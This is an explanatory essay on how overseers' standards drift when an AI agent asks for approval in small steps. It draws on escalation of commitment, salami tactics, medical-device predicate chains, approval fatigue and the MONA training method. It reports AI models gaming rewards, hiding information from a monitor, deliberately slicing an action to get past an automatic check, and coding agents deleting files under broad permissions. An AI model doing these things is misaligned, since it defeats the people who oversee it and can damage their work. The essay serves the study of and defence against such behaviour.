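One participant, a developer, twice marked an output as bad while thinking it acceptable, to be consistent with earlier marks. This suggests that a wish for consistency can slow the drift in standards, because someone who has rejected several outputs may keep rejecting. The ticket manager's past verdicts are all approvals, so the same wish would speed up the drift.

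*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found a similar shift among domain experts and lay users. Some themes in their criteria faded as they reviewed outputs and wrote new criteria, and reviewing could change what evaluators thought important even when they had already set criteria grounded in their field. The paper also raises the question of whether the criteria really drifted or people were just responding to the particular outputs in front of them, a doubt that applies to all such findings. Concrete examples may narrow a reviewer's attention for an hour without changing what they would say a week later.

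To separate the two, researchers have to show people the same thing twice. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*) did this with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher rated seven research ideas in their own field, six written by an AI system and one by people, and then rated a second set of seven, typically about three weeks later. The idea written by people was the same both times, but participants didn't know that one would be repeated.

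On average, researchers rated the repeated idea 0.44 points higher the second time on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so this change could be due to chance. Individual ratings changed much more than the average. The usual measure of agreement between a person's first and second ratings was about 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a single researcher's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confident that the researcher's opinion had changed. The importance that researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities stayed about the same. Neither the time between rounds nor the quality of the ideas shown just before the repeated one explained the changes in ratings. Seeing the AI system's ideas in the first round might have shifted people's baseline, but the study's design could not isolate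 that effect.

The average rating shows less drift than the study's title suggests, so the study is better evidence that expert judgement is noisy. Noise is still a problem for an overseer, because the agent decides when to ask. Suppose the manager's standard never moves, but on one day in ten the manager is in a generous mood and would accept a limit of 5 days. If moods on different days are unrelated, an agent that asks on 14 separate days has about a 77% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁴) of getting at least one approval. One approval is enough to change the limit, even if the other 13 requests are refused.

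Zhang and colleagues also tuned their AI evaluator to the researchers' first ratings and let it choose the ideas for the second round. Its agreement with those ratings improved, but the apparent gain in the quality of the new ideas disappeared once they corrected for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. This is a problem for any agent that works from a prediction of its overseer's approval, as Christiano's Arthur does, because a prediction based on old ratings may be less accurate for the same person a month later.

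### When nobody remembers the original standard

A standard can also move without anyone changing their mind. In a 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its careers as the natural state and measures later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have fallen further, and that lower level becomes the new baseline. Over several generations the fish can almost vanish while every scientist reports a moderate decline. Pauly thought old anecdotes could help correct this, such as one about a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting caught in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, the sea between Denmark and Sweden.

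The ticket desk could drift in the same way through staff turnover. Suppose each manager remembers the limit in force on their first day and never accepts one more than two days shorter. The limit can then fall from 30 days to 20 over five managers without any of them changing their standard. The fourth manager, who started when the limit was 24 days, may not know that it was ever 30.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA, which did keep records, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The design did not allow for hot gas to damage these seals, but it had done so on several earlier flights. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, judged that a margin of safety remained, and used what they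 had accepted as the baseline for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. She argued that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures, so the case closely resembles a series of sincere approvals.

The shuttle case is unusual because the original standard was written down. The early design documents show that engineers expected no damage, so a reader can tell that the standard had changed when the organisation later accepted some. Overseers of AI agents rarely write down what they would refuse before the first request arrives.

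Histories of this kind cannot show how common the pattern is. Vaughan studied the shuttle because it was destroyed, and organisations that gradually relax a rule without coming to harm are rarely studied. Nor can these histories show that gradualness mattered, since that depends on whether the same engineers would have stopped the flights if the worst damage had appeared on the first one. Every safe flight also gave the engineers some information about the seals, however badly they used it, so a historian has to distinguish a standard that slipped from one that people revised for a reason.

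### A rule that compares each device with an earlier one

The rules of some approval systems let each newly approved item become the reference point for the next. The best-documented example is the main route to market for medical devices in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't require a clinical trial for most moderate-risk devices. Under section 510(k) of the law on medical devices, a manufacturer can instead show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, which regulators call the *predicate*. Once the FDA has cleared the new device, it can serve as the predicate for the next.

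In terms of the model, substantial equivalence is the tolerance and the predicate is the reference point. If a manufacturer always picks the latest device as its predicate, *a* = 1. The standard can move even when reviewers are careful and remember the first device in the chain, because the law requires them to ask whether each new device is equivalent to its predicate. Regulators may never have examined even the first device, since products already on sale when the law took effect in 1976 could serve as predicates.

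Statisticians worry about the same problem in drug trials. A new drug may only have to be not much worse than the current one, and it can then become the standard for judging the next. Statisticians call the resulting decline in effectiveness biocreep.

The ASR XL was an artificial hip made by DePuy in which both the ball and the socket were metal. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents to trace the ASR XL's whole chain of predicates back more than five decades, through 95 devices. They included 15 femoral heads and sleeves (the ball of the joint and its fitting) and 52 acetabular components, which replace the socket. Metal-on-metal hips had existed for much of that time, and early designs had fallen out of favour because of premature wear and implant failure.

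In 2010, the registry of joint replacements for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation on the joint within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and recalled it worldwide in 2010. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, Ardaugh and colleagues wrote that the process had cleared a device that nobody had shown to be safe and effective. They thought a clinical trial might have exposed the problem, since Australian registry data revealed it within nine months. Kim, writing for the University of California, reports that Redberg said many patients and even doctors don't know how many devices are on sale without clinical data.

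The ancestry shows how a long series of comparisons can take the place of evidence that nobody gathered. It is weaker evidence that quality declined step by step. Most of the 95 devices may have been about equally good, with one late design change causing the trouble. In that case, a single clearance needed a trial, and finding the fault did not require examining the whole series. The case is also a failure that someone chose to investigate, and the same route has cleared many devices that worked well.

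Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, notes that when devices are linked in a "daisy chain" of predicates, it quickly becomes hard to see how anyone established that a particular device was equivalent to anything.

Nearly all medical devices that use AI have come to market through the FDA's 510(k) process. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 691 AI devices on the FDA's list from 1995 to 2023, of which 668 took this route. Of the 368 whose summaries described the type of study, six had a randomized trial. By December 2025 the list had grown to 1,357 devices, three of which had been tested on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

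The rules let manufacturers cite old or recent predicates, so a long chain forms only if they choose recent ones. Makers of AI devices do. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 AI devices that the agency authorized in 2024. Of these, 159 took the 510(k) route, and the researchers could identify a predicate for 155. Half of the predicates had been on the market for 2.2 years or less. The 155 devices relied on 141 different main predicates, and 137 of those had also come through 510(k), so nearly every chain goes back at least one more step. More than a third of the predicates contained no machine learning, which suggests that "substantially equivalent" can cover a considerable change in how a device works.

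Almarie and colleagues looked only one generation back, at each device's predicate and how the FDA had cleared it. Their figures establish that the conditions for drift exist among AI devices, but not that the devices are getting worse. The devices may well be getting better, since software that reads X-rays has improved quickly and manufacturers have commercial reasons to outdo the products they cite. Finding out would require comparing performance along a chain of devices, which the public summaries seldom allow. Only 49 of the 168 gave both sensitivity, the share of sick patients a device correctly flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly passes.

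The FDA has also begun to let manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future updates to a device's algorithm for the agency to authorize in advance. The reviewer judges these changes together before the first one happens, which is much closer to an advance verdict than separate clearances are. The plan covers only updates that the manufacturer can specify beforehand. Of the 168 devices, 28 had such a plan.

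## Salami tactics, or change cut into pieces small enough to pass

A chain of medical devices can drift away from the first one without anyone intending it. But someone who wants a particular end state can exploit the same weakness by asking for it in pieces that each fall within the overseer's tolerance.

Most accounts credit the name "salami tactics" to Mátyás Rákosi, who led Hungary's Communist Party after the Second World War. Rákosi described how his party had got rid of the country's leading party, the Smallholders, one slice at a time. The communists called the party's right wing fascist until the Smallholders expelled it. They then turned on the centre, and after that on the more independent members of the left, until only willing partners remained. The historian Norman Stone thought the phrase might have come from Zoltán Pfeiffer, an anti-communist opponent of Rákosi.

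Each expulsion also removed the people most likely to resist the next one. An AI agent could gain a similar advantage if its early requests eliminated the reports an overseer would use to judge later requests.

### Why nobody refuses a slice

The classic analysis of salami tactics is by the economist Thomas Schelling, in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his book on military threats, *Arms and Influence* (1966). He illustrates them with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades without going deeper, then goes a little deeper. Soon the parents are calling to the child not to swim out of sight.

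The parents' rule fails partly because it is vague. Schelling argued that most commitments are, because nobody can define their details exactly, and that even the most careful statutes and contracts leave areas of doubt. Some breaches are also too small to justify enforcing the rule. People settle out of court to avoid the cost of a lawsuit, and a country won't start a war because a few drunken soldiers wandered across its border. An intruder can keep each trespass that small and pass it off as an accident. If someone objects, the intruder withdraws without losing face, but if nobody does, the trespass becomes a precedent and the next one can go further.

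An example with invented numbers shows why the ticket manager might behave like the parents. Suppose that refusing a proposal takes the manager 30 minutes of argument, and that each two-day cut does harm the manager would spend 10 minutes to avoid. No single cut is worth refusing. All 14 cuts together do 140 minutes' worth of harm, so one refusal that ended the series would be worthwhile. But if the agent asks again after each refusal, the manager would have to spend 420 minutes refusing all 14 times, and giving in is better than that.

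The political scientist James Fearon formally modeled a similar problem in a 1996 paper, *Bargaining over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, in which states bargain over things, such as territory, that make their owner stronger in the next round. In a simplified version, two countries each hold half of a region. Every year one of them demands a slice, and the other must hand it over or fight for the whole region. The defender's chance of winning equals the share it holds, a war does it damage worth 20% of the region, and it values next year 90% as much as this one.

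Giving up a slice delays the war by a year, which saves the defender a tenth of the war's cost, or 2% of the region. Each year, handing over 2% is therefore no worse for the defender than fighting. After 15 years it holds only 20%. A war would now cost as much as the defender could expect to win, so it surrenders the rest.

The defender in Fearon's model foresees every demand and never makes a mistake. It loses everything because refusing means war and it cannot commit in advance to fighting over the first 2%. An aggressor who believed such a commitment and wanted to avoid war would not make the first demand. The country has a better excuse than the ticket manager, for whom refusing means only an awkward half hour.

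### What a clear line changes

Schelling compared the orders "Stop where you are" and "Go back". The first is simple because both sides can see the present position, while the second raises the question of how far. A visible boundary is easier to defend than to restore after somebody has crossed it. The United States had warned against weapons in Cuba, but part of the warning was unclear or not credible, and the Soviet Union installed missiles. By the time President Kennedy decided to resist, he had to make the Soviets remove the missiles, which Schelling considered more complicated than keeping them out.

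Under a rule against "drastic cuts", the ticket desk manager has no clear basis for rejecting the agent's proposal of 18 days instead of 20. If the rule is that the limit never goes below 20 days, the manager can reject that proposal and the next one without an argument. The number 20 may be no better than 19 or 21, but a fixed minimum creates a visible difference between the cut that crosses it and the cuts before it, which a continuous scale otherwise lacks.

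A clear line rules out some good proposals, such as 18 days for a category of ticket that nobody reopens. It also applies only to the setting it was written for, so an agent that cannot go below 20 days might propose fewer reminders instead. And because everyone knows where the line is, requests tend to be at or near the limit.

For commitments that resist exact definition, Schelling suggested building a reputation for sometimes reacting when one doesn't have to, which he compared to placing an occasional booby trap at random. The support manager could pick one proposal in five at random and compare it with the original 30 days. Over 14 proposals, the chance of at least one check is about 96% (1 − 0.8¹⁴). An agent that plans ahead and knows about the checks has less reason to start slicing. The checks won't deter an agent without a plan, but they may still catch the drift.

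### How an AI agent might come to slice

Rákosi and the child both knew what they wanted. An AI agent can make the same series of requests without any such knowledge, and the right countermeasure depends on what causes the slicing.

The agent may split the change on purpose, having worked out that the manager would refuse a two-day limit but approve a series of smaller cuts. The nearest documented case is a long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026. It got past an automatic check, not a human approver, in steps that could each look acceptable. The model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the check, which is unusually good evidence of planning. OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it with a monitor that reviews whole trajectories. The case shows that a current model can deliberately break up a forbidden action, but OpenAI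 presented it as an example and did not report how often this happens.

Training may also favour small cuts. Suppose a developer rewards an agent whenever the overseer approves a proposal. Early in training the agent suggests cuts of all sizes, but the overseer approves only the small ones, so training makes those more common. The agent ends up proposing cuts of two days at a time. It can do this without having the goal of staying within a two-day limit.

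A change may also arrive in small pieces. Every week the agent receives a report that the queue is slightly too long, and every week it proposes a slightly shorter limit. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, describes an intrusion detection system that raises false alarms, so somebody narrows its criteria a little to stop them. Each adjustment is defensible, but together they make the system less and less able to detect intruders. Heath offers this as a strategy that an automated system could learn, but an honest engineer who deals with one false alarm at a time could produce the same result.

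The approval record looks the same in all of these cases, so to tell them apart, someone has to change the agent's circumstances and watch how its requests change.

| What the tester does | An agent that plans | An agent shaped by past approvals | An agent given small tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent it no longer needs approval | Goes straight to its target | Keeps making cuts of the size that used to pass | Keeps answering each report with a small cut |
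| Refuses anything over one day | Switches to one-day cuts as soon as it notices | Keeps asking for two days until further training | Asks for whatever the latest report calls for |
| Sets the whole queue target on the first day | Slices if it expects a refusal | Slices | Proposes the whole change at once |
| Asks at the start where the limit will end | Knows, but may not tell | Has no settled answer | Has no settled answer |

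These predictions follow from the definitions, not from experiments, and real agents won't fit them neatly. A language model can adjust to a refusal within a single conversation, so an agent shaped by past approvals might also switch to one-day cuts quickly. The origins of slicing can also combine, as when training on approvals teaches a model to plan around its overseer. The most informative test is probably to give the agent the whole target at once. If it still slices the change, it has some reason other than the way its work arrives.

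### Training an agent one step at a time

If training can teach an agent to split a change into pieces small enough to pass, different training might prevent it. In a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method puts into practice an idea close to Christiano's approval-directed agents.

The method modifies reinforcement learning, in which a developer gives an agent numerical rewards and adjusts it so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that come later. In a state *s*, the agent learns to choose the action *a* with the highest value of r(*s*, *a*) + V(*s*′), where V(*s*′) is the total reward it can expect from the next state onwards. Because of the second term, the agent learns to plan, but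 it also learns to set things up early so that it can collect an undeserved reward later.

Farquhar and colleagues call the result a *multi-step reward hack*. The agent follows an undesired strategy and gets a high total reward that requires at least two of its steps, none of which is enough on its own.

MONA drops V(*s*′) and trains the agent to choose the action with the highest value of r_I(*s*, *a*) + r_A(*s*, *a*), where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In practice, the developer lets the agent carry out whole tasks, splits the record of each into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and trains the agent as if the task ended at that step. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only when the overseer can see why they would help.

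Suppose the ticket agent can leave the customer survey alone or propose to stop sending it. The manager rates leaving it alone at 0.3 and stopping it at 0.2. If the survey continues, complaints reach the manager, who rates the next cut to the limit at 0.4. Without the survey, no complaints arrive, and the manager rates the next cut at 1. Ordinary training compares 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 with 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 and teaches the agent to stop the survey. MONA compares only 0.3 with 0.2 and teaches the agent to leave the survey alone, even if the manager doesn't notice that stopping it would hide complaints.

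### The three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which cheating takes more than one step. In two of them, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks.

In the programming task, the model writes ten tests for a piece of software and then writes the software itself. Another model grades the tests for correctness but not for how much they cover, and the code earns more reward the more of those tests it passes. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them but did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower reward in training, but its code did better on the separate tests. These results are averages over ten runs of each method.

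In the loan task, the model summarises an application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers made the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded answer, while the applicant's finances predict it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than that while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same facts less favourably for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without this change.

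Hidden signals of this kind are easy to mistake for evasion. The team later found that in one run it had accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model was rewarded more for mentioning nationality. The model still hid nationality, with nearly the same results. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality in such decisions. Concealment is therefore weak evidence that an agent was trying to get past an overseer, which makes it harder to identify planned slicing from behaviour alone.

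The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and collect two rewards. According to data that Farquhar's team released and Heath analysed, an ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended thing 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the intended thing 99.9% of the time. In one of the original team's three ordinary training runs, though, the agent never learned to cheat.

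In another test, the team started MONA training with an agent that always cheated. The agent stopped cheating in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task, which suggests that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering how to cheat.

The researchers designed these simple environments to bring out cheating. The results show that MONA can remove an incentive to cheat where one exists, but they give little evidence of how common such incentives are when companies train commercial agents.

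### What it costs

An agent trained with MONA should, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, which is a real loss when the reward is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took the move for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who would have rated it a blunder could not have taught it. The loss depends on the overseer. They prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the approval perfectly reflects future value. If the approval reflects how well an imperfect expert would do from each state onwards, MONA does at least as well as that expert. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought better monitoring was enough.

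The overseer also has to base approval on a prediction of how an action will turn out. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the summary again, because the frozen copy used the hidden signal to get a better result. An overseer who waits to see how an action turned out and rewards it accordingly restores the incentive that MONA was meant to remove.

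Real overseers are less reliable than the perfect approval signal in the camera task, so Heath tested the effect of replacing it with a signal that simple statistical models had learned from examples. The best agent never cheated but did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the lack of cheating may reflect incompetence. His training runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most settings only once. The experiment doesn't show whether longer training would make the agent competent or cause cheating to return.

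### Which slicing MONA prevents

MONA is most useful against multi-step planning that training would otherwise teach. Suppose a developer rewards the ticket agent only when the queue falls below a target that takes 14 cuts to reach. Ordinary training credits the first cut with part of that final reward, so the agent learns to start and continue the series. MONA credits the first cut only with its own immediate reward and the manager's rating of it.

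A model can also plan for reasons that this training didn't create. It may have picked up the habit earlier, or it may come up with a plan split into small steps while working on a task. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA only removes an incentive and can't guarantee that the agent won't cheat over several steps. OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether its model's persistence came from the kind of reward that MONA would have withheld.

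MONA gives much less protection against slices that training selects because each one gets approved. If every two-day cut earns a good rating when the agent proposes it, no cut depends on a later one for its reward. Such a series is not a multi-step reward hack by the paper's definition, and the agent would learn to produce it as readily under MONA as under ordinary training. The forward-looking part of the approval could stop it. A manager who asks where the limit will end up if they keep saying yes would rate the cuts lower as they approach the point the manager wouldn't accept, while a manager who compares 16 days only with 18 would not.

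MONA changes training to remove an agent's incentive to slice up its work, so it cannot help when the work arrives in small pieces and the agent has no such incentive.

Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. This helps catch a harmful action but can make drift worse, because the overseer sees less of the whole change in each step. An overseer who also sees the history can guard against both. Under MONA, approval cannot depend on what happened after an action, but the overseer can use everything that happened before it. Showing the manager the original 30 days on every request would therefore not restore the agent's incentive to plan ahead.

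## How earlier approvals make the next one easier

When the ticket agent asks for a 16-day limit, the manager has already approved six cuts. Those approvals changed the setting and probably the manager's idea of a normal limit. They may also have changed how the manager treats the next request, whatever it contains. The manager now has six decisions to defend, is used to clicking yes, and may have picked an option that lets later cuts through without a prompt. Any of these can get the seventh cut through even if the manager's standard for a good limit hasn't changed.

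### Defending an earlier decision

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, proposed that bad results can lead the person who made a decision to put even more into it, a pattern now known as escalation of commitment. He tested the idea with 240 business students, who played an executive at a company with $10 million in research and development money to give to one of its two main divisions. Some students chose the division themselves, while others read that a predecessor had chosen it. Some then learned that the division had done well over the next five years, and others that it had done badly. All of them then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

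Students who had chosen a division and seen it do badly gave it an average of about $13 million, while the averages in the other three groups were between about $8 million and $9 million. The students who inherited the choice got the same bad news and gave about $9 million, so a struggling division's need for money doesn't explain the extra $4 million. The difference seems to come from having made the first decision. Staw's explanation was self-justification: people want their earlier choice to look right, and more money gives it a chance to.

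Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. The *Knee-deep in the big muddy* entry in FORRT's public catalogue of replications lists one attempt with mixed results and a failed one from 2021. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which followed a plan registered in advance, found partial support for Staw's claim about responsibility. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled studies of what makes people escalate and found that responsibility for the first decision raised escalation on average. So did the money and time already spent and how close the project was to completion, which can also influence somebody who made none of the earlier decisions. Responsibility probably has some effect, but Staw's $4 million is not a reliable estimate of its size.

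At the ticket desk, escalation can only begin once something visibly goes wrong, because until then the manager has no failing decision to defend. Suppose complaints double when the limit reaches 12 days, after nine approvals. The agent proposes 10 days, arguing that a shorter queue will free staff to deal with the complaints. Refusing would mean admitting that some of the nine approvals were mistakes, so the manager has a motive to find the argument convincing. Escalation explains none of the cuts made before the complaints, so it better explains why drift continues after a warning than how it starts.

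People may have good reason to want to look consistent. In three experiments with 3,888 people, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021, *Staying the course*) found that observers rated decision makers who stuck with a course as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money. A manager who reverses nine of their own decisions by restoring the 30-day limit may be right about the customers and still lose standing with colleagues.

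If responsibility is part of the problem, an organisation can hand later decisions to somebody else. In *Banking on Commitment*, a study of commercial lending, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that closer monitoring or a change of decision maker reduced escalation. However, some lenders resisted downgrading a borrower's risk rating when the bank might intervene, and they escalated their commitment to those borrowers. A support manager who knows they will lose control of the settings if they report complaints has a similar reason to play complaints down. In a working organisation, Dunegan tested the advice to give the first and later decisions to different people, and found conditional support for it.

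Against drift, a handover helps only if the original 30-day setting goes with it, since staff turnover can itself shift the standard.

Some overseers are now language models, like the one that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting Out of the Big Muddy*, gave language models a two-stage investment task similar to Staw's. Models that decided alone or advised an investor escalated very little. When models deliberated as equals, they escalated in 99% of trials, compared with 46% when they had unequal ranks. In a scenario that put the decision maker under heavy organisational and personal pressure, the models gave about 69% of the money to the failing division.

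These results suggest that a single model reviewing one action at a time is fairly safe from escalation, and that a panel of models is much less safe. But the trials used a large investment that had already failed, and didn't test whether a model would approve 14 small changes. A reviewer that sees only the latest change also can't see any earlier approvals to defend.

### From a small favour to a large one

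An earlier yes can also make another more likely when nothing has gone wrong. In 1966, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later they called again and asked to send five or six men to spend two hours in the house listing every household product. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of women who were asked only about the visit. In a third group, women agreed to answer the questions but were never asked them, and 33% accepted the visit, so most of the effect seemed to depend on carrying out the small favour. The technique is called *foot-in-the-door*, a term from salespeople's slang.

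In a second experiment, the large request was to put up a big, ugly road-safety sign in the front garden. Only 17% of households agreed when they had received no earlier request, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a small sign on the same subject. Nearly half agreed even when the earlier favour was on another subject and a different person had asked for it. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favour come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

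Later studies found a smaller effect. Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the studies in 1983 and found a weak effect on average, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the opposite one. In a 1999 review, Jerry Burger gave one reason the results varied. People can become less willing to agree if the same person makes a second request right after the first, perhaps because they feel they have done their share. The ticket agent makes every request itself and can ask again within the hour.

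Escalation and foot-in-the-door look alike in an approval record because both show one approval following another. In escalation, the person is responsible for a failing course of action, and continuing it protects their earlier decision. In foot-in-the-door, the first approval changes how the person sees themselves, and the first request may have gone well. A manager who is escalating would cling to a short limit after complaints but would treat a request about refunds like any other. A manager who has come to see themselves as someone who lets the agent get on with its job might find the refund request easier to approve too, even without complaints.

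The foot-in-the-door effect is also a weaker explanation of the 14 cuts than it seems, because the cuts never grow, whereas Freedman and Fraser's second request was far larger than the first. If the effect occurs at the desk, it would appear when an agent that has had several two-day cuts approved asks for a ten-day one.

### Approving out of habit

Repetition alone can wear down an overseer's attention, even when the overseer has no past failure to justify and has not come to see themselves differently. This is usually called *approval fatigue*, a term that covers both tiredness, which rest can cure, and habit, which rest may not cure. The evidence consists of self-reports, assumed curves for how attention declines, and researchers' observations, and only the observations measure attention.

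For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others about how they handle requests from coding agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent kept "asking for similar permissions".

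These are self-reports from volunteers, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have grown careless than admit it. The answers are more useful as evidence of when people pay closer attention. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 64% said they look harder at unexpected requests. A cut from 18 days to 16 deletes nothing and, after six similar cuts, is no longer unexpected, so it is the kind of request that gets the least scrutiny.

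*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own logs, reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with around 750 sessions. The figures don't show how closely anyone was watching or why experienced users chose the setting.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring attention itself. In the study, 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third, it had a defect that made the visible checks fail, and in the rest, it had a defect that passed the checks, so participants could find it only by reading the code carefully or testing it themselves. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for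 which the researchers had results. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success appears to have been enough to undo the alertness that the failure had produced. However, the sample was very small, since the 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues found the pattern only after splitting the data. Across all the tasks, people were no better at catching hidden defects after a visible failure than before one.

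Repetition does not always make an overseer worse. The same people caught 28% of hidden defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. The researchers had shown them the results of the first round, which may have taught them to look harder, though practice could also explain the improvement.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising a system for long periods can do more than tire people. Drawing on decades of automation research, they claim that supervisors lose the skills they would need to correct the system. Their paper makes a case from other people's evidence, and this loss would take longer to appear than any of the experiments above lasted. If they are right, a manager who had only supervised the system would, even when rested, be a worse judge of ticket limits than one who had handled tickets all along.

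Harm sometimes follows when nobody is really reviewing an agent's actions. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action; some reports involved both. People rarely post about sessions in which automatic approval worked, so these counts don't show how often harm occurs or how much risk automatic approval adds.

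Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, does give a fatigue curve, but an assumed one. The imaginary reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity *C*. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching one by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. After *ℓ* reviews, the reviewer's reliability is therefore

r(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches 80% of dangerous actions at a load of 35 reviews, 50% at 50, and 20% at 65 or more.

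Turan applied the curve to 125 agent actions that a language model had scored for risk. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review. Turan notes that nobody fitted the curve to real people, so both percentages depend on its assumed shape. Even if that shape is wrong, asking about everything protects less than asking about some things, as long as attention falls steeply enough with volume. In that case, someone who wants a bad request approved can also bury it among harmless ones.

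In Turan's model, 14 requests would not tire the ticket manager. Fatigue would matter only if the cuts arrived among hundreds of other prompts, which is likely when one agent runs much of a support desk. More importantly, all of this research concerns single bad actions, whereas in drift each two-day cut is acceptable by itself. Even a rested reviewer who reads every word might approve it. Fatigue probably adds to drift by making the manager less likely to look up the earlier cuts, but none of these studies tested that.

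### One yes for many actions

So far the manager has answered every request, but approval software often lets users skip later ones. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user had asked it to replace one word in one file. Codex displayed the script it proposed to run, and one of the possible answers was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The command `sed -i` edits a file in place. A user who picks that answer is looking at a one-word change, but the permission covers later edits made with the same command, whatever they change.

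A *standing permission* is an approval that also covers later actions of the same kind. What counts as the same kind depends on what the software can recognise, usually the name of a command or tool, whereas people are more likely to think in terms of effects. Zhong and colleagues point out that a single command can have very different effects depending on its arguments, and that permission to run a setup script covers whatever somebody has put in it.

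Permissions also outlast the reason for granting them. In one of the 290 reports, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deleting files so the agent could remove some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Suppose the ticket desk's prompt for the third cut offers to stop asking about changes to the closing limit. The manager is satisfied with 24 days and accepts, so the agent can make the remaining 11 cuts without asking. The manager has technically approved all 14 cuts, but their last approval was for a limit of 24 days, and the limit would end up at 2. If the manager had instead allowed cuts only down to 20 days, they would have avoided the next two prompts, and the agent would have had to ask before going lower. The software would need to let the manager set that number.

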